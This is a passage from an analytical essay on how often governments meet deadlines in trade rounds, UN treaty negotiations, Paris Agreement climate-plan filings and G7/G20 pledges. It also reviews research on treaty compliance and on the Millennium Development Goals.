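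The March 2026 conference in Cameroon was supposed to begin a wider reform of the organisation. The chair's summary and the Director-General's statement, both reprinted in *MC14 Reactions* (2026), show that ministers had seven texts to consider.

| Text | Result in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Small economies | Adopted, already approved in Geneva |
| Flexible product standards for developing countries | Adopted, already approved in Geneva |
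| Fishing subsidies | Adopted, but only to continue the talks |
| WTO reform declaration and work plan | Sent back to Geneva |
| Ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions | Sent back to Geneva |
| Limits on certain patent complaints | Sent back to Geneva |
| Package for the least developed countries | Sent back to Geneva |

Ministers adopted three of seven texts (43 per cent), or one of five (20 per cent) excluding the two that officials had settled beforehand.

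The 1998 ban on electronic duties is a useful test because it was due to expire by 31 March 2026 unless ministers renewed it. They could not agree on how long to extend it, as Bloomberg Government's *WTO Talks End With No Deal to Extend E-Commerce Tariff Ban* (2026) reported, and it lapsed. By the end of the conference, 66 members with about 70 per cent of world trade had agreed on a way to bring a separate agreement on electronic commerce into effect among themselves.

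The conference chair recommended that members adopt the reform plan by May. The agenda circulated two days before the May meeting already suggested they wouldn't, according to Geneva Watch's *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026). Türkiye dropped its objection to extending the ban on duties, but Brazil did not, and the outstanding decisions moved to July. Another meeting, in October, ended with no decision on reform or the ban, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

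The chair's explanation in March was "we ran out of time". Cameroon's government gave the other members a fuller account in September, quoted in Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026). The government wrote that ministers usually come for the opening and that "the vast majority leave the country before the decision-making phase has begun". It listed the same problem at the conferences of 2017, 2022, 2024 and 2026. Better scheduling would help, but it would not have changed Brazil's position.

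### Regional promises

Smaller groups of countries have also promised free trade by a given year. In December 1994 the leaders of 34 countries in the Americas pledged to finish negotiating a free trade area by 2005. The United States refused to negotiate over its farm subsidies, and Brazil would not accept the American proposals on patents and investment. At their November 2005 summit in Argentina, the leaders stated in writing that they disagreed about whether to continue the talks, and they never reached an agreement.

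A month before the Americas pledge, leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum met at Bogor, Indonesia, and promised "free and open trade and investment" by 2010 for industrialised members and by 2020 for the rest. They did not define "free and open". In 2010 they reviewed 13 economies, praised their progress and acknowledged that work remained. Average tariffs in the region fell from about 14 per cent in 1994 to about 5 per cent by 2019, roughly 60 per cent of the way to zero. In 2020 the leaders adopted a new vision for 2040. The Bogor goals are best scored as partly met, although some of the tariff cuts, such as those China made when it joined the WTO in 2001, would probably have happened without the pledge.

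Sixteen Asian and Pacific countries began negotiating the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership in 2012, aiming to finish by the end of 2015. India left the talks, and the other fifteen countries signed the agreement in November 2020, almost five years late.

The best regional result came from the European Economic Community, whose six founders agreed in 1957 to remove the tariffs between them over 12 years, by the end of 1969. They finished in July 1968, 18 months early. But they were carrying out a timetable in a treaty they had already signed, so their target was closer to an action pledge than to a negotiation deadline, and their success is a poor guide to talks that have yet to produce a text.

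### How long trade talks take

The most direct statistical evidence covers how long trade talks last, not how late they finish. *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (Moser and Rose, 2012) lists the start and end of every world round and analyses 88 regional deals agreed between 1988 and 2009. The table compares its figures for the last three rounds with the time ministers first allowed.

| Round | Participants | Months allowed | Months taken |
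|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 102 | 27 | 74 |
| Uruguay | 123 | 51 | 91 |
| Doha | 153 | 38 | 301 by December 2026, unfinished |

The Tokyo Round took 2.7 times as long as planned and the Uruguay Round 1.8 times. In 2001 ministers allowed less time for the Doha Round than either of those rounds had taken, though it had more countries and a longer agenda. The last round to finish in about 38 months, the time allowed for Doha, was the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, which had 62 participants. A forecaster in 2001 could have made this comparison without knowing anything about farm policy.

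Moser and Rose attributed the growing length of the rounds to the growing number of participants. The early rounds fit this pattern only loosely, since 38 countries took seven months in 1950–51 and 26 countries took 22 months in 1960–62. Eight completed rounds are too few to separate the effect of more participants from that of longer agendas, so Moser and Rose turned to regional deals.

Those 88 deals took 28 months on average. Moser and Rose estimated the chance that talks still under way would end in a given month. Their results imply that doubling the number of partners lowers that chance by about 36 per cent. Talks between countries in different regions are about half as likely to end in a given month as similar talks within one region. Richer countries and those more open to trade finish sooner. The amount the partners export to each other made no measurable difference, which surprised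 Moser and Rose.

The 28-month average is too short to forecast new talks because the sample includes only signed deals, which excludes failures such as the Americas talks. Moser and Rose did not record the dates negotiators had promised, so their results cannot give an on-time rate. The measured length also depends on which events count as the start and end. A VoxEU summary that uses another source for the world rounds gives the Kennedy Round 42 months instead of 37, although its figures for Tokyo and Uruguay are the same.

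Having many countries at the table may slow world trade talks partly because, under WTO rules, a tariff cut offered to one member normally goes to all. A country can therefore gain from others' bargains while offering little itself, which gives it a reason to wait. *Bargaining Delay in Multilateral Trade Negotiations*, the first chapter of a University of Wisconsin thesis, examines this kind of spillover as a possible cause of delay.

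### Ten missed dates or one late round?

| Promise | First date | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| European customs union | End of 1969 | Complete in July 1968 | None |
| Tokyo Round | 1975 | Ended in November 1979 | Almost 4 years |
| Uruguay Round | December 1990 | Ended in December 1993 | 3 years |
| Doha Round | 1 January 2005 | No agreement | Almost 22 years so far |
| Free trade area of the Americas | 2005 | Abandoned | No end date |
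| Patent amendment | 1 December 2007 | In force in January 2017 | 9 years |
| Bogor goal, industrialised economies | 2010 | Partly met | Not completed |
| End of farm export subsidies | End of 2013 | Ban in December 2015, with exceptions | 2 years for the main ban |
| Trade facilitation text | 31 July 2014 | Adopted in November 2014 | 4 months |
| Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership | End of 2015 | Signed in November 2020 | Almost 5 years |
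| Bogor goal, all economies | 2020 | Partly met | Not completed |
| Fishing subsidies | 2020 | Partial deal in June 2022 | 18 months for the first part |
| Dispute settlement reform | End of 2024 | No agreement | Almost 2 years so far |
| WTO reform plan | May 2026 | No agreement by October 2026 | At least 5 months |

Governments met one of these 14 promises on time (7 per cent), met five late, partly met four and did not meet the other four. Including the late ones, they met six, or 43 per cent. These promises became well known, often because they failed, so the rate for all trade deadlines is probably higher.

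The 14 rows are also not all independent. The patent, export subsidy, customs and fishing promises all came out of the Doha agenda and depended on the same members, who had the same disagreements. Merging these four with the Doha Round, and combining the two Bogor goals and the two recent WTO reform promises, leaves eight cases, of which one (13 per cent) finished on time.

The problem is more serious for the ten Doha dates in the earlier table. Members had agreed to treat nearly all the subjects as a single package, so nothing was settled until everything was. Governments could not draft their tariff lists without the farm formulas, and there could be no final deal without the lists. Once the farm talks were stuck, members had almost no chance of meeting the later dates. Members also set more dates because they were late, since they would not have needed a second deadline if the talks had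 ended on time.

Suppose four of five negotiations finish on their first date, and the fifth misses nine dates before meeting its tenth. The success rate is 80 per cent when counting negotiations that met their first date, but only 36 per cent (five of 14) when counting dates, because ten of the 14 dates belong to the slow negotiation.

Treating the dates as independent also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If ten unrelated deadlines all failed, a forecaster could be fairly sure that the true on-time rate was below about 26 per cent, because at that rate all ten would fail only one time in 20. If the ten failures count as only one, the same test rules out only rates above 95 per cent.

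The three rounds had at least 21 target dates: three for Tokyo, seven for Uruguay, and eleven for Doha, including the G20's 2010 target. Negotiators met two of them (10 per cent), both in 1993, and missed the first deadline in all three rounds. The 10 per cent figure would change if the farm and industrial formulas were counted as separate promises, or if the rest of the 20 or so tasks set for 2006 were included.

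A forecast for a new negotiation should use first deadlines, counted once per negotiation, while a forecast for talks that are already late should use revised end dates. The three rounds had nine revised end dates, and negotiators met one of them (11 per cent), the 15 December 1993 date. That rate is a rough starting point for judging a postponed deadline, but the nine dates come from only three negotiations.

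## Do other treaty talks and national filings meet their deadlines?

Governments met the first deadline in six of 13 UN treaty negotiations opened since 2000 (46 per cent), a much better record than in trade talks. The median delay was eight months. Governments are less punctual with the climate plans that each writes alone. Only 13 of the 195 parties to the Paris Agreement filed their latest plan by the due date in February 2025, although 167 had done so by November 2026.

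### Thirteen negotiations chosen by a rule

To keep famous failures from dominating the sample, the table includes only talks that meet four conditions. They were opened in 2000 or later by the UN General Assembly, a UN health or environment body, or the members of a treaty made under one of these bodies. All members could take part. The talks aimed for a new global agreement rather than an amendment to an existing one. Their mandate set an end date or final session that has now passed.

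"Delivered" is the date when negotiators did what the mandate asked, which usually meant settling the final text. Ratification often takes years more.

| Subject | Mandate | Promised | Delivered | Delay | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Jan 2002 | End of 2003 | Oct 2003 | None | In force since 2005 |
| Damage from modified organisms | Feb 2004 | Feb 2008 | Oct 2010 | 32 months | In force since 2018 |
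| Sharing benefits from genetic resources | Mar 2006 | Oct 2010 | Oct 2010 | None | In force since 2014 |
| Tobacco smuggling | July 2007 | Nov 2010 | Nov 2012 | 24 months | In force since 2018 |
| Climate (Copenhagen) | Dec 2007 | Dec 2009 | Dec 2012, no treaty | 36 months | Overtaken by Paris |
| Mercury | Feb 2009 | Feb 2013 | Jan 2013 | None | In force since 2017 |
| Arms trade | Dec 2009 | July 2012 | Apr 2013 | 8 months | In force since 2014 |
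| Climate (Paris) | Dec 2011 | End of 2015 | Dec 2015 | None | In force since 2016 |
| Nuclear weapons ban | Dec 2016 | July 2017 | July 2017 | None | In force since 2021 |
| High seas | Dec 2017 | June 2020 | Mar 2023 | 32 months | In force since January 2026 |
| Cybercrime | May 2021 | Sept 2024 | Aug 2024 | None | Open for signature since October 2025 |
| Pandemics | Dec 2021 | May 2024 | May 2025, annex missing | 12 months | Not yet open for signature |
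| Plastics | Mar 2022 | End of 2024 | No agreement | 23 months so far | Talks resume in March 2027 |

Two of the verdicts are debatable. The committee on cybercrime planned to finish in February 2024 but needed another session that summer. It counts as on time because its mandate was to give the General Assembly a draft during the Assembly's 78th session, which ran until September 2024, and it settled the text in August. Using the February date instead would lower the on-time rate to five in 13 (38 per cent).

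The other is Copenhagen. The 2007 mandate called for "an agreed outcome" at the 2009 conference, but the conference only took note of an accord that a smaller group of leaders had drafted. Governments adopted a decision titled "agreed outcome" three years later in Doha, after they had opened the talks that led to Paris. Anyone who expected a treaty from the 2007 mandate would count it as never met. Counting it that way doesn't change the median, because Copenhagen is in the slower half either way.

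The consensus rule delayed the arms trade treaty. The first conference ran out of time in July 2012, and Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked agreement on the last day of a second one, 28 March 2013. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a treaty, and won the vote by 154 to 3 five days later. WTO members had no such alternative when India blocked agreement in 2014 or when Brazil did in 2026.

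A treaty text finished on time can also achieve less than it appears to. Negotiators finished the nuclear weapons ban on the last scheduled day, but none of the nuclear-armed states, which had the most to object to, took part.

### How much depends on the sample

The eight best-known negotiations are probably the two on climate and those on mercury, arms, the high seas, cybercrime, pandemics and plastics. Three of the eight met their deadline, and the median delay was ten months. Three of the five less famous talks finished on time.

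The rule also excludes some agreements that were reached on time. A group of willing governments negotiated the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the UN and finished within the year they had set. Members of the Montreal Protocol promised in November 2015 to agree a phase-down of a family of refrigerant gases during 2016, and did so that October, but by amending the existing treaty. Adding both would bring the total to eight of 15 on time (53 per cent). Including treaties from the UN's intellectual property agency would probably raise the rate further. In 2022 its members decided to hold two treaty conferences by the end of 2024, and both produced a treaty in 2024, one after more than two decades of preparatory talks. Negotiations with later deadlines, such as those on a tax convention due in 2027 and on autonomous weapons, cannot be scored yet.

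A fair range for the on-time rate is therefore about 40 to 55 per cent. The trade figure of one in 14 came from a list of prominent promises, so selection probably explains part of the difference between the two records. Some of the difference must be real, though, because all three world trade rounds with a published end date missed that date.

Late UN talks also met a larger share of their replacement deadlines than the trade rounds did. The seven late negotiations had 11 replacement deadlines that have now passed, and governments met five of them (45 per cent), compared with one of nine for the trade rounds. The high seas talks needed three replacements. The coronavirus pandemic pushed their final session from 2020 to March 2022. That session and another in August ended without an agreed text, and delegates finished in March 2023.

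### Two agreements still unfinished

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) missed their May 2024 deadline for a pandemic agreement and adopted the main text on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. The agreement counts as only a year late because negotiators postponed the hardest part, an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing". Under this system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Countries cannot sign the agreement until members adopt the annex.

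The annex was due in May 2026, and members missed that date too. The following month, *Open Letter to Leaders of G7, G20, Brics and All Nations* (allAfrica, 2026), an appeal from Geneva and Brasília, urged governments to finish what the world had started. After the September session, Ramakrishnan (2026) reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that a few delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. That same month, one of the accord's original architects warned that delay could harm the process (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). In November, members reaffirmed the new date of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). If they meet it, the complete agreement will be three years late.

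The plastics talks have not produced even a partial result. They began in 2022 with a two-year timeline, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). PINA reported that the session in Busan, South Korea, which was supposed to be the last, adjourned in December 2024. Another session in Geneva collapsed in August 2025. The chair, Julio Cordano, has since written a guide with options for each article. Campaigners quoted in SEJ's *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'* (2026) think the guide weakens the treaty.

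The main dispute is over whether to limit plastic production. About 100 countries want the treaty to address it, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. Cordano thinks the differences can be resolved and a deal is possible at the next session, in Nairobi in March 2027. That deal would be about 27 months late and might not include production limits.

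### How one institute counted missed climate plans

Governments ought to find it easy to file their climate plans under the Paris Agreement (NDCs) on time, because each plan needs the consent of only one government, while a treaty text needs the consent of many.

The International Institute for Environment and Development, a research institute in London, found that countries missed 59 per cent of deadlines to submit climate plans over about a decade. According to its press release, *Countries missing deadlines to submit climate plans more than half the time* (2023), the institute compared the number of plans submitted on time with the number of countries that owed one for each of five deadlines. The release does not give the totals, but its counts produce the same 59 per cent if there were 195 parties throughout.

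| Deadline | Plans owed | Filed in time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the 2015 Paris conference | 195 | 147 | 75% |
| End of 2020 | 195 | 73 | 37% |
| First date in 2021 | 122 | 38 | 31% |
| Second date in 2021 | 84 | 30 | 36% |
| End of 2022 | 195 | 34 | 17% |
| Total | 791 | 322 | 41% |

The method counts a slow country several times. If a government filed its plan in 2023 when it was due in 2020, that one late document counts as three misses. But removing the two 2021 dates makes little difference, and the share missed is still 57 per cent.

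The last row matters more, because without it the share of missed deadlines falls to 52 per cent. The 2021 Glasgow climate conference asked countries to strengthen their 2030 targets by the end of 2022 "as necessary", and IIED treated all 195 as required to submit a new plan. A government that considered its target adequate could argue that it did not need to submit one.

IIED was lenient about the deadline. Governments had agreed to file plans nine to 12 months before the relevant climate conference, which meant by February 2020 for the conference planned for that November. Only five countries met that date, according to Dunne (2025), *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*, an analysis for the climate news site Carbon Brief. IIED instead used the end of 2020, by which time 73 had filed. Using the date ten months later raised the on-time rate from 3 to 37 per cent.

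### The 2025 round, month by month

The next plans, with targets for 2035, were due on 10 February 2025, nine months before the COP30 conference in Belém, Brazil. Dunne counted 13 of 195 parties that submitted on time, so 93 per cent missed the date, which the headline rounds up to 95. Three months later, 21 parties had submitted plans. A chart in IIED's *Six months out from COP30, only 21 countries have submitted* (2025) labels all 21 "on time", but eight were late.

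Later counts are harder to compare because the European Union and its 27 members file one joint plan, but the UN climate secretariat, the UNFCCC, counts them as 28 parties. UNFCCC's *2023 NDC Synthesis Report* (2023), for example, lists 168 plans covering all 195 parties. For counts made after the EU filed in early November 2025, subtracting 27 from the number of parties that have filed gives the number of separate plans. The United States left the agreement in January 2026, which reduced the totals to 194 parties and 167 plans.

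| Date | Months late | Parties | Share of parties | Separate plans | Share of plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | 0 | 13 | 7% | 13 | 8% |
| 8 May 2025 | 3 | 21 | 11% | 21 | 13% |
| 30 September 2025 | 8 | 64 | 33% | 64 | 38% |
| 9 November 2025 | 9 | 113 | 58% | 86 | 51% |
| 31 December 2025 | 11 | 128 | 66% | 101 | 60% |
| 18 February 2026 | 12 | 134 | 69% | About 107 | 64% |
| 31 August 2026 | 19 | 154 | 79% | 127 | 76% |
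| 18 November 2026 | 21 | 167 | 86% | 140 | 84% |

The September figure comes from UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), and the early November figure from UNFCCC's update, *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025). The December count comes from UNDP, the UN's development agency. The February 2026 figure is from WRI's Climate Watch tracker, as quoted in Climate Policy Initiative's *New NDCs*, and the August figure is in Sustainability Online's *Progress on climate policy 'substantially insufficient'* (2026).

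The last row comes from UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text for the November 2026 conference in Türkiye. Governments could not agree on that decision, as UN climate chief Simon Stiell confirmed in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026), but they did not disagree about the number of plans.

For 9 November 2025, WRI counts 108 countries and the UN counts 113, although both include the EU and its members. WRI's February figure may therefore be a few countries too low, but the shape of the curve would stay the same.

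On either basis, the median party filed in early November 2025, about nine months late. The EU's single filing accounts for much of the apparent jump in the UN's count that autumn. Between 30 September and 9 November the count rose by 49 parties, but governments submitted only 22 new plans.

The countries that missed the February deadline produced 83 per cent of world emissions. EU officials said that the bloc's legislative process made the date "basically impossible", and Australia waited for its election. Unnamed Indian officials told the Indian Express that they were in "no hurry", and linked the content of their plan to disappointment over climate finance. By the end of the year, India and Argentina were the only G20 members that had not filed a plan.

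Filing on time did not guarantee a lasting commitment. The United States was among the 13 that filed on time, because the Biden administration submitted its plan in December 2024, a month before Donald Trump took office. Trump's government then left the agreement, and IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* interprets this as abandoning the plan.

The previous round was slower. Counting from February 2020, 73 parties had filed by the end of that year, compared with 128 at the same stage in 2025. The pandemic had closed government offices and moved the conference to 2021, so the faster pace in 2025 may not mean that governments have become more punctual. By September 2023, 180 of 195 parties (92 per cent) had filed a new or updated plan. If the current round follows the same path, a small group of parties will still not have filed in 2028.

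### The date that governments worked towards

Four days before the February 2025 deadline, Stiell said that "taking a bit more time" to produce first-rate plans made sense. He added that plans had to arrive by September to be included in the secretariat's report on the combined effect of all the pledges, which governments would read before COP30.

Governments had faced almost no consequences for missing the February date, but any that missed September would be left out of the report. Filings sped up as September ended. Between 8 May and 26 September, about 32 countries filed, or one every four or five days. Dunne and Nam counted 53 filings by 26 September (*Half of global emissions covered by 2035 climate pledges after UN summit*, 2025). The UN's total four days later was 64, so about 11 more plans had arrived.

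A UN climate summit in New York on 24 September probably contributed to the rush, along with the report's cut-off. More than 100 countries spoke there. Dunne and Nam watched the six hours of footage and found that many had already filed their pledges or were only promising to file later, though some media outlets reported that all of them had announced new ones.

The September deadline worked better than the February one, but most governments still missed it. Of the 182 parties that were already late, 51 (28 per cent) filed in time for the report. The UN warned that plans covering about 30 per cent of world emissions could not support broad global conclusions. If February and September count as two deadlines, as they would under IIED's method, governments met 17 per cent of the 2025 deadlines. Adding this round to the institute's five earlier dates raises the share of deadlines missed from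 59 to 67 per cent.

COP30, which opened on 10 November, had a larger effect. UNDP counted 53 parties filing that month. Of these, 28 were the EU and its members, which share one plan. The 53 parties therefore filed 26 plans, about a quarter of those submitted by the end of the year. Over 50 other parties expected to file at the conference delayed until 2026 for political or operational reasons. Filing then slowed to less than one party a week until the next conference approached. An earlier UNFCCC draft put the total at 163 on 9 November 2026, so four more parties filed in the next nine days.

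In February 2025, a forecaster should have put the chance of a given country filing on time at about 5 per cent, based on the previous round and the 13 countries that met the deadline. The estimate should have been nearer 60 per cent for filing by the opening of the conference, and above 80 per cent for filing within two years.

Parties are also due to file their second report on emissions and progress towards their targets by 31 December 2026. By mid-November 2026, 140 of 194 parties (72 per cent) had submitted the first, which was due at the end of 2024. The least developed countries and small island states may file these reports at their own discretion, so not all of the other 54 are late.

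## Which promises are kept, and do missed ones still help?

Governments most often keep promises that are cheap, within their control and close to what they already planned to do. Such promises are also less valuable, so a high success rate can be a sign of low ambition. It is harder to judge whether missed targets still help. Child deaths fell faster after 2000, when governments set a goal that they later missed, but nobody has shown that the goal caused the faster decline.

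### An agency, a working tool and a budget

Jolly compared how the UN followed up on its development goals. For smallpox, WHO helped countries write plans, gave technical advice, paid for what was missing and tracked the results. For the economic growth goals of the 1960s, UN officials mostly encouraged governments and reported the outcome some years later.

Developing countries met the growth goal on time, while WHO ended smallpox ten months late. But growth depended on a world boom that the UN did not control, whereas WHO could send more vaccinators to places where smallpox persisted. When the UN later set a goal of 7 per cent growth a year, only about 15 developing countries reached it in the 1980s and fewer in the 1990s.

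Having an agency does not guarantee success. WHO also ran a campaign to eradicate malaria, which Jolly lists among the outright failures. Smallpox was easier to eradicate because one dose of vaccine protected people for years and the virus had no animal host. Malaria had no vaccine, and mosquitoes evolved resistance to the insecticide DDT. Six of the eight goals that Jolly considered largely achieved were in health, where WHO and UNICEF were most active, but only one of the six was met on time.

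It is also easy to misjudge whether a goal is cheap. An early estimate put the extra cost of the 1990 child immunisation goal at $1.2 billion a year. UNICEF spent $150 million in 1990 and $79 million in 1995. Those sums exclude what governments and families contributed, and in 1990 parents made some 600 million trips to have about 100 million children vaccinated. The goal was cheap for the donors who backed it but not easy to meet.

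G7 compliance scores show the same pattern. *G7 performance on development* (Dobson, 2026) reviews 62 development promises made between 1996 and 2024 and finds an average compliance score of 77 per cent. The high scores consistently came from low-cost actions directly within leaders' control. By contrast, *G7 France: The Évian Summit* gives 63 per cent for a promise of strong growth after the COVID-19 pandemic and 50 per cent for a promise to restore growth to the level expected before it. Compliance scores mainly reward effort, so the gap between the two kinds of promise would probably be wider if the scores measured results.

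### Do dates and sums of money help?

Dobson found that development promises with a one-year time limit averaged 90 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for all development promises. The gap is much smaller for climate promises. Pirzada (2026), in *G7 performance on climate change*, gives 76 per cent for those with a deadline of one year or longer, against 74 per cent for all 103 graded climate promises.

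Kirton and Rapson, in *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, analysed 5,407 compliance grades for 277 promises the G20 made between 2008 and 2018. Promises with a specific date scored about 15 points lower than others, after allowing for national income, the year and other features of the promise. Promises with more binding language scored about 12 points higher.

Rapson and Kirton (2024), in *AI for Global Governance*, repeated the exercise with 7,940 G20 grades up to 2021. By their count, the G20 fully met 54 per cent of its promises and the G7 62 per cent. They present their results as changes in probability, but some are too large for that. A 110 per cent rise for promises on economic policy would take 54 per cent to 113 per cent. The figures make sense as changes in the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), so the table converts them to probabilities, starting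 from 54 per cent.

| Feature of a G20 promise | Change in the odds | Rough chance of full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a sum of money | −55% | 35% |
| Mentions a date | −40% | 41% |
| Covers several years | −37% | 43% |
| Uses more binding language | +37% | 62% |
| Ministers met before the summit | +55% | 65% |

Kirton and Rapson suggest that a date makes compliance harder. A date also makes failure easier to see, because a grader can find some action to reward when a promise is vague, but not when a deadline has been missed. The G7's one-year promises may do well because leaders set short deadlines for small tasks, such as holding a meeting, and long ones for large tasks, such as halving the digital gender gap by 2030. If so, the size of the task matters more than the date.

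These patterns don't reliably predict whether a particular promise will be kept. All the features together, including economic conditions, explained only 7 to 8 per cent of the variation in grades. The effect of a promise's subject can also be opposite in the two groups. Promises on "international cooperation" had 138 per cent higher odds of compliance in the G7 but 40 per cent lower odds in the G20.

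A more flexible model, combining 500 decision trees, correctly predicted 88 per cent of G7 grades and 86 per cent of G20 grades in data set aside for testing. Members' grades for the same promise tend to be similar, so the model will be as accurate for a new summit only if the test data contained whole promises it had never seen. The model gave the G20's 2023 promise on repairing the WTO's dispute system by 2024 a 40 to 50 per cent chance of being kept, and WTO members then missed the deadline.

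### Checking, and the starting level

A 1978 protocol on pollution from oil tankers allows an unusually direct test of monitoring, because it dealt with one problem in two ways. It limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, and it required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that seawater never mixed with oil. *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* (Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer, 2025) reports that tankers almost fully complied with the tank rule, although the tanks were expensive, but that ships continued to discharge more oil than the limits allowed.

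An inspector in port can see whether a ship has the tanks, but nobody watches most of the ocean. Owners who ignored the tank rule also risked losing access to a huge market, because the United States had threatened in 1977 to require the tanks on every tanker entering its ports.

There is less evidence that published scorecards have such an effect on governments. In *When Do Global Performance Assessments Influence Policy Behavior?*, Parks and Masaki (2017) noted that researchers knew little about when these assessments change what states do.

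A generous baseline predicts success better than most of these features. Under the Kyoto Protocol, all 13 formerly communist countries stayed below their caps without buying credits, compared with 14 of the other 23 countries.

### When high compliance means that little was asked

In the early 1990s, scholars now known as the managerial school drew encouraging lessons from the record of treaties. The best known, the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states usually obey treaties with little threat of punishment. They attributed failures mainly to vague wording, a lack of money or skilled staff, and the time that change takes. They therefore recommended help, clearer rules and discussion, and thought sanctions would do little good.

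Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, largely accepted that states comply with their treaties, but not that this shows enforcement matters little. Governments choose which treaties to write and sign, and often choose ones that require little. Compliance therefore has to be judged against a treaty's depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Suppose a country's emissions would have fallen from 100 units to 82 anyway. A treaty that requires 80 has a depth of two units, and full compliance with it is no evidence that states would obey one requiring 50. Deeper treaties give states more reason to cheat, so Downs and colleagues expected them to need more enforcement.

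Europe's acid rain agreement fits this argument well. In 1985, 21 governments signed a protocol to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1995, and the signatories met the target. Britain, Poland and the United States stayed out. But by 1983, before the protocol was negotiated, most West European countries had already committed to large cuts. Sweden and Norway were receiving pollution from other countries, Germans feared for their forests, and France had calculated that nuclear power would reduce its emissions anyway.

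The managerial school's answer, which the Chayeses set out before the criticism appeared, is that negotiating a treaty changes what governments believe their interests to be, so the behaviour they "would have shown anyway" is partly a result of the treaty. European governments signed a general convention on air pollution in 1979, and by 1983 they had spent years sharing research under it. The timing doesn't show whether the convention changed their views, because domestic alarm was growing over the same years. Benveniste and colleagues give most of the credit to domestic causes.

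Both sides can also cite the ozone treaty, the clearest case of a deep agreement that states obeyed. It restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries outside the treaty, a form of enforcement. It also paid developing countries' costs, and when Russia fell behind, other members responded mainly with supervision and money. Because governments combined enforcement with assistance, the case cannot show which was necessary.

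Downs and colleagues' argument implies that bolder promises should fail more often. G7 promises with stronger verbs scored higher, but verbs measure ambition poorly. For national climate plans, *The Ambition Trap* (2025) describes the opposite risk, that governments facing no enforcement will pledge ever larger cuts that they lack the will or ability to deliver. Most of those plans are not yet due, so the evidence so far is about their prospects, not their results.

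### Why leaders promise too much

If leaders promised only what they expected to deliver, they would beat their targets about as often as they missed them. In climate, trade and development, they miss far more often. Von Furstenberg (2008) argues in *Performance Measurement under Rational International Overpromising Regimes* that this is partly because promising more than anyone expects can help a government win elections, and not simply because of bad forecasting. Overpromising can also be productive "up to a point", presumably because ambitious targets prompt some extra effort.

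If overpromising is systematic, an observer can predict it and adjust for it. The invented countries that promised to cut emissions from 100 to 80 reached 88. If similar countries have usually delivered half of the cuts they promised, an observer would have expected 90, so these countries did slightly better than expected despite missing their target by a wide margin. Von Furstenberg proposed this kind of adjustment and applied it to the Kyoto Protocol, using a statistical model to estimate how much each country would overpromise.

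The adjusted figure is useful for ranking governments and for forecasting, but it doesn't excuse a broken promise. A government that promised 80 and reached 88 still missed its target. The method also works only if leaders continue to overpromise by about the same amount, and they may double their promises if voters learn to halve them.

Earlier work by von Furstenberg and Daniels shows that some economic promises work by changing what people expect, so they cannot work if everyone discounts them. For example, if firms and unions believe that a government will bring inflation down, they settle for smaller rises in prices and wages, and inflation falls with less unemployment.

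Battaglini and Harstad (2016) offer a related explanation for environmental treaties. In their model, leaders facing re-election tend to sign treaties that are overambitious and too weak to ensure compliance. Whether a weak treaty is carried out depends on who wins the next election, so voters who care about the environment have a reason to re-elect the leader who signed it. Automatic penalties would bind the rival party too, so the election would matter less. On this account, leaders leave out enforcement deliberately, and summit hosts cannot fix that by drafting more carefully.

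### Did progress speed up after 2000?

A missed target can still do good if it speeds up progress. Jolly argues that the UN's Water Decade of the 1980s did this. By his figures, access to safe water and sanitation grew faster in that decade than in the 1970s or the 1990s.

Researchers have studied the Millennium Development Goals more closely. UN estimates show that the death rate of children under five fell by 1.8 per cent a year in the 1990s and by 3.9 per cent a year from 2000 to 2015. At the slower pace, the rate would have been about 57 deaths per 1,000 births in 2015 instead of 43. Governments still missed their target of 30, but about a quarter fewer young children died that year than the old trend implied.

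Other indicators did less well, and researchers disagree about the overall picture. Fukuda-Parr, Greenstein and Stewart (2013), in *How Should MDG Success and Failure be Judged*, argued that it is fairer to judge countries by whether progress sped up than by whether they hit the target. They compared each country's pace before and after the goals were set and found no general acceleration across most indicators, although sub-Saharan Africa did relatively well. Friedman (2013), in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals*, looked for the year each trend changed. About half the indicators showed no change of pace, and about a third sped up before 2001, too early for the goals to be the cause.

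*Change of Pace* (McArthur and Rasmussen, 2018) used data for more of the period. It estimated that faster progress saved about 21 to 30 million lives compared with a continuation of earlier trends, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The gains were concentrated in child survival, maternal health, HIV and tuberculosis.

None of these studies has a control group, since the goals applied to the whole world at once, and much else changed around 2000. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, began work in January 2000, months before the Millennium Declaration. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria followed in 2002, and a large American HIV programme in 2003. The goals may have helped these bodies raise money, but the bodies' own budgets are the more direct explanation for the gains. The biggest gains came where an agency had a tool to distribute, which is also what separates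 smallpox from malaria.

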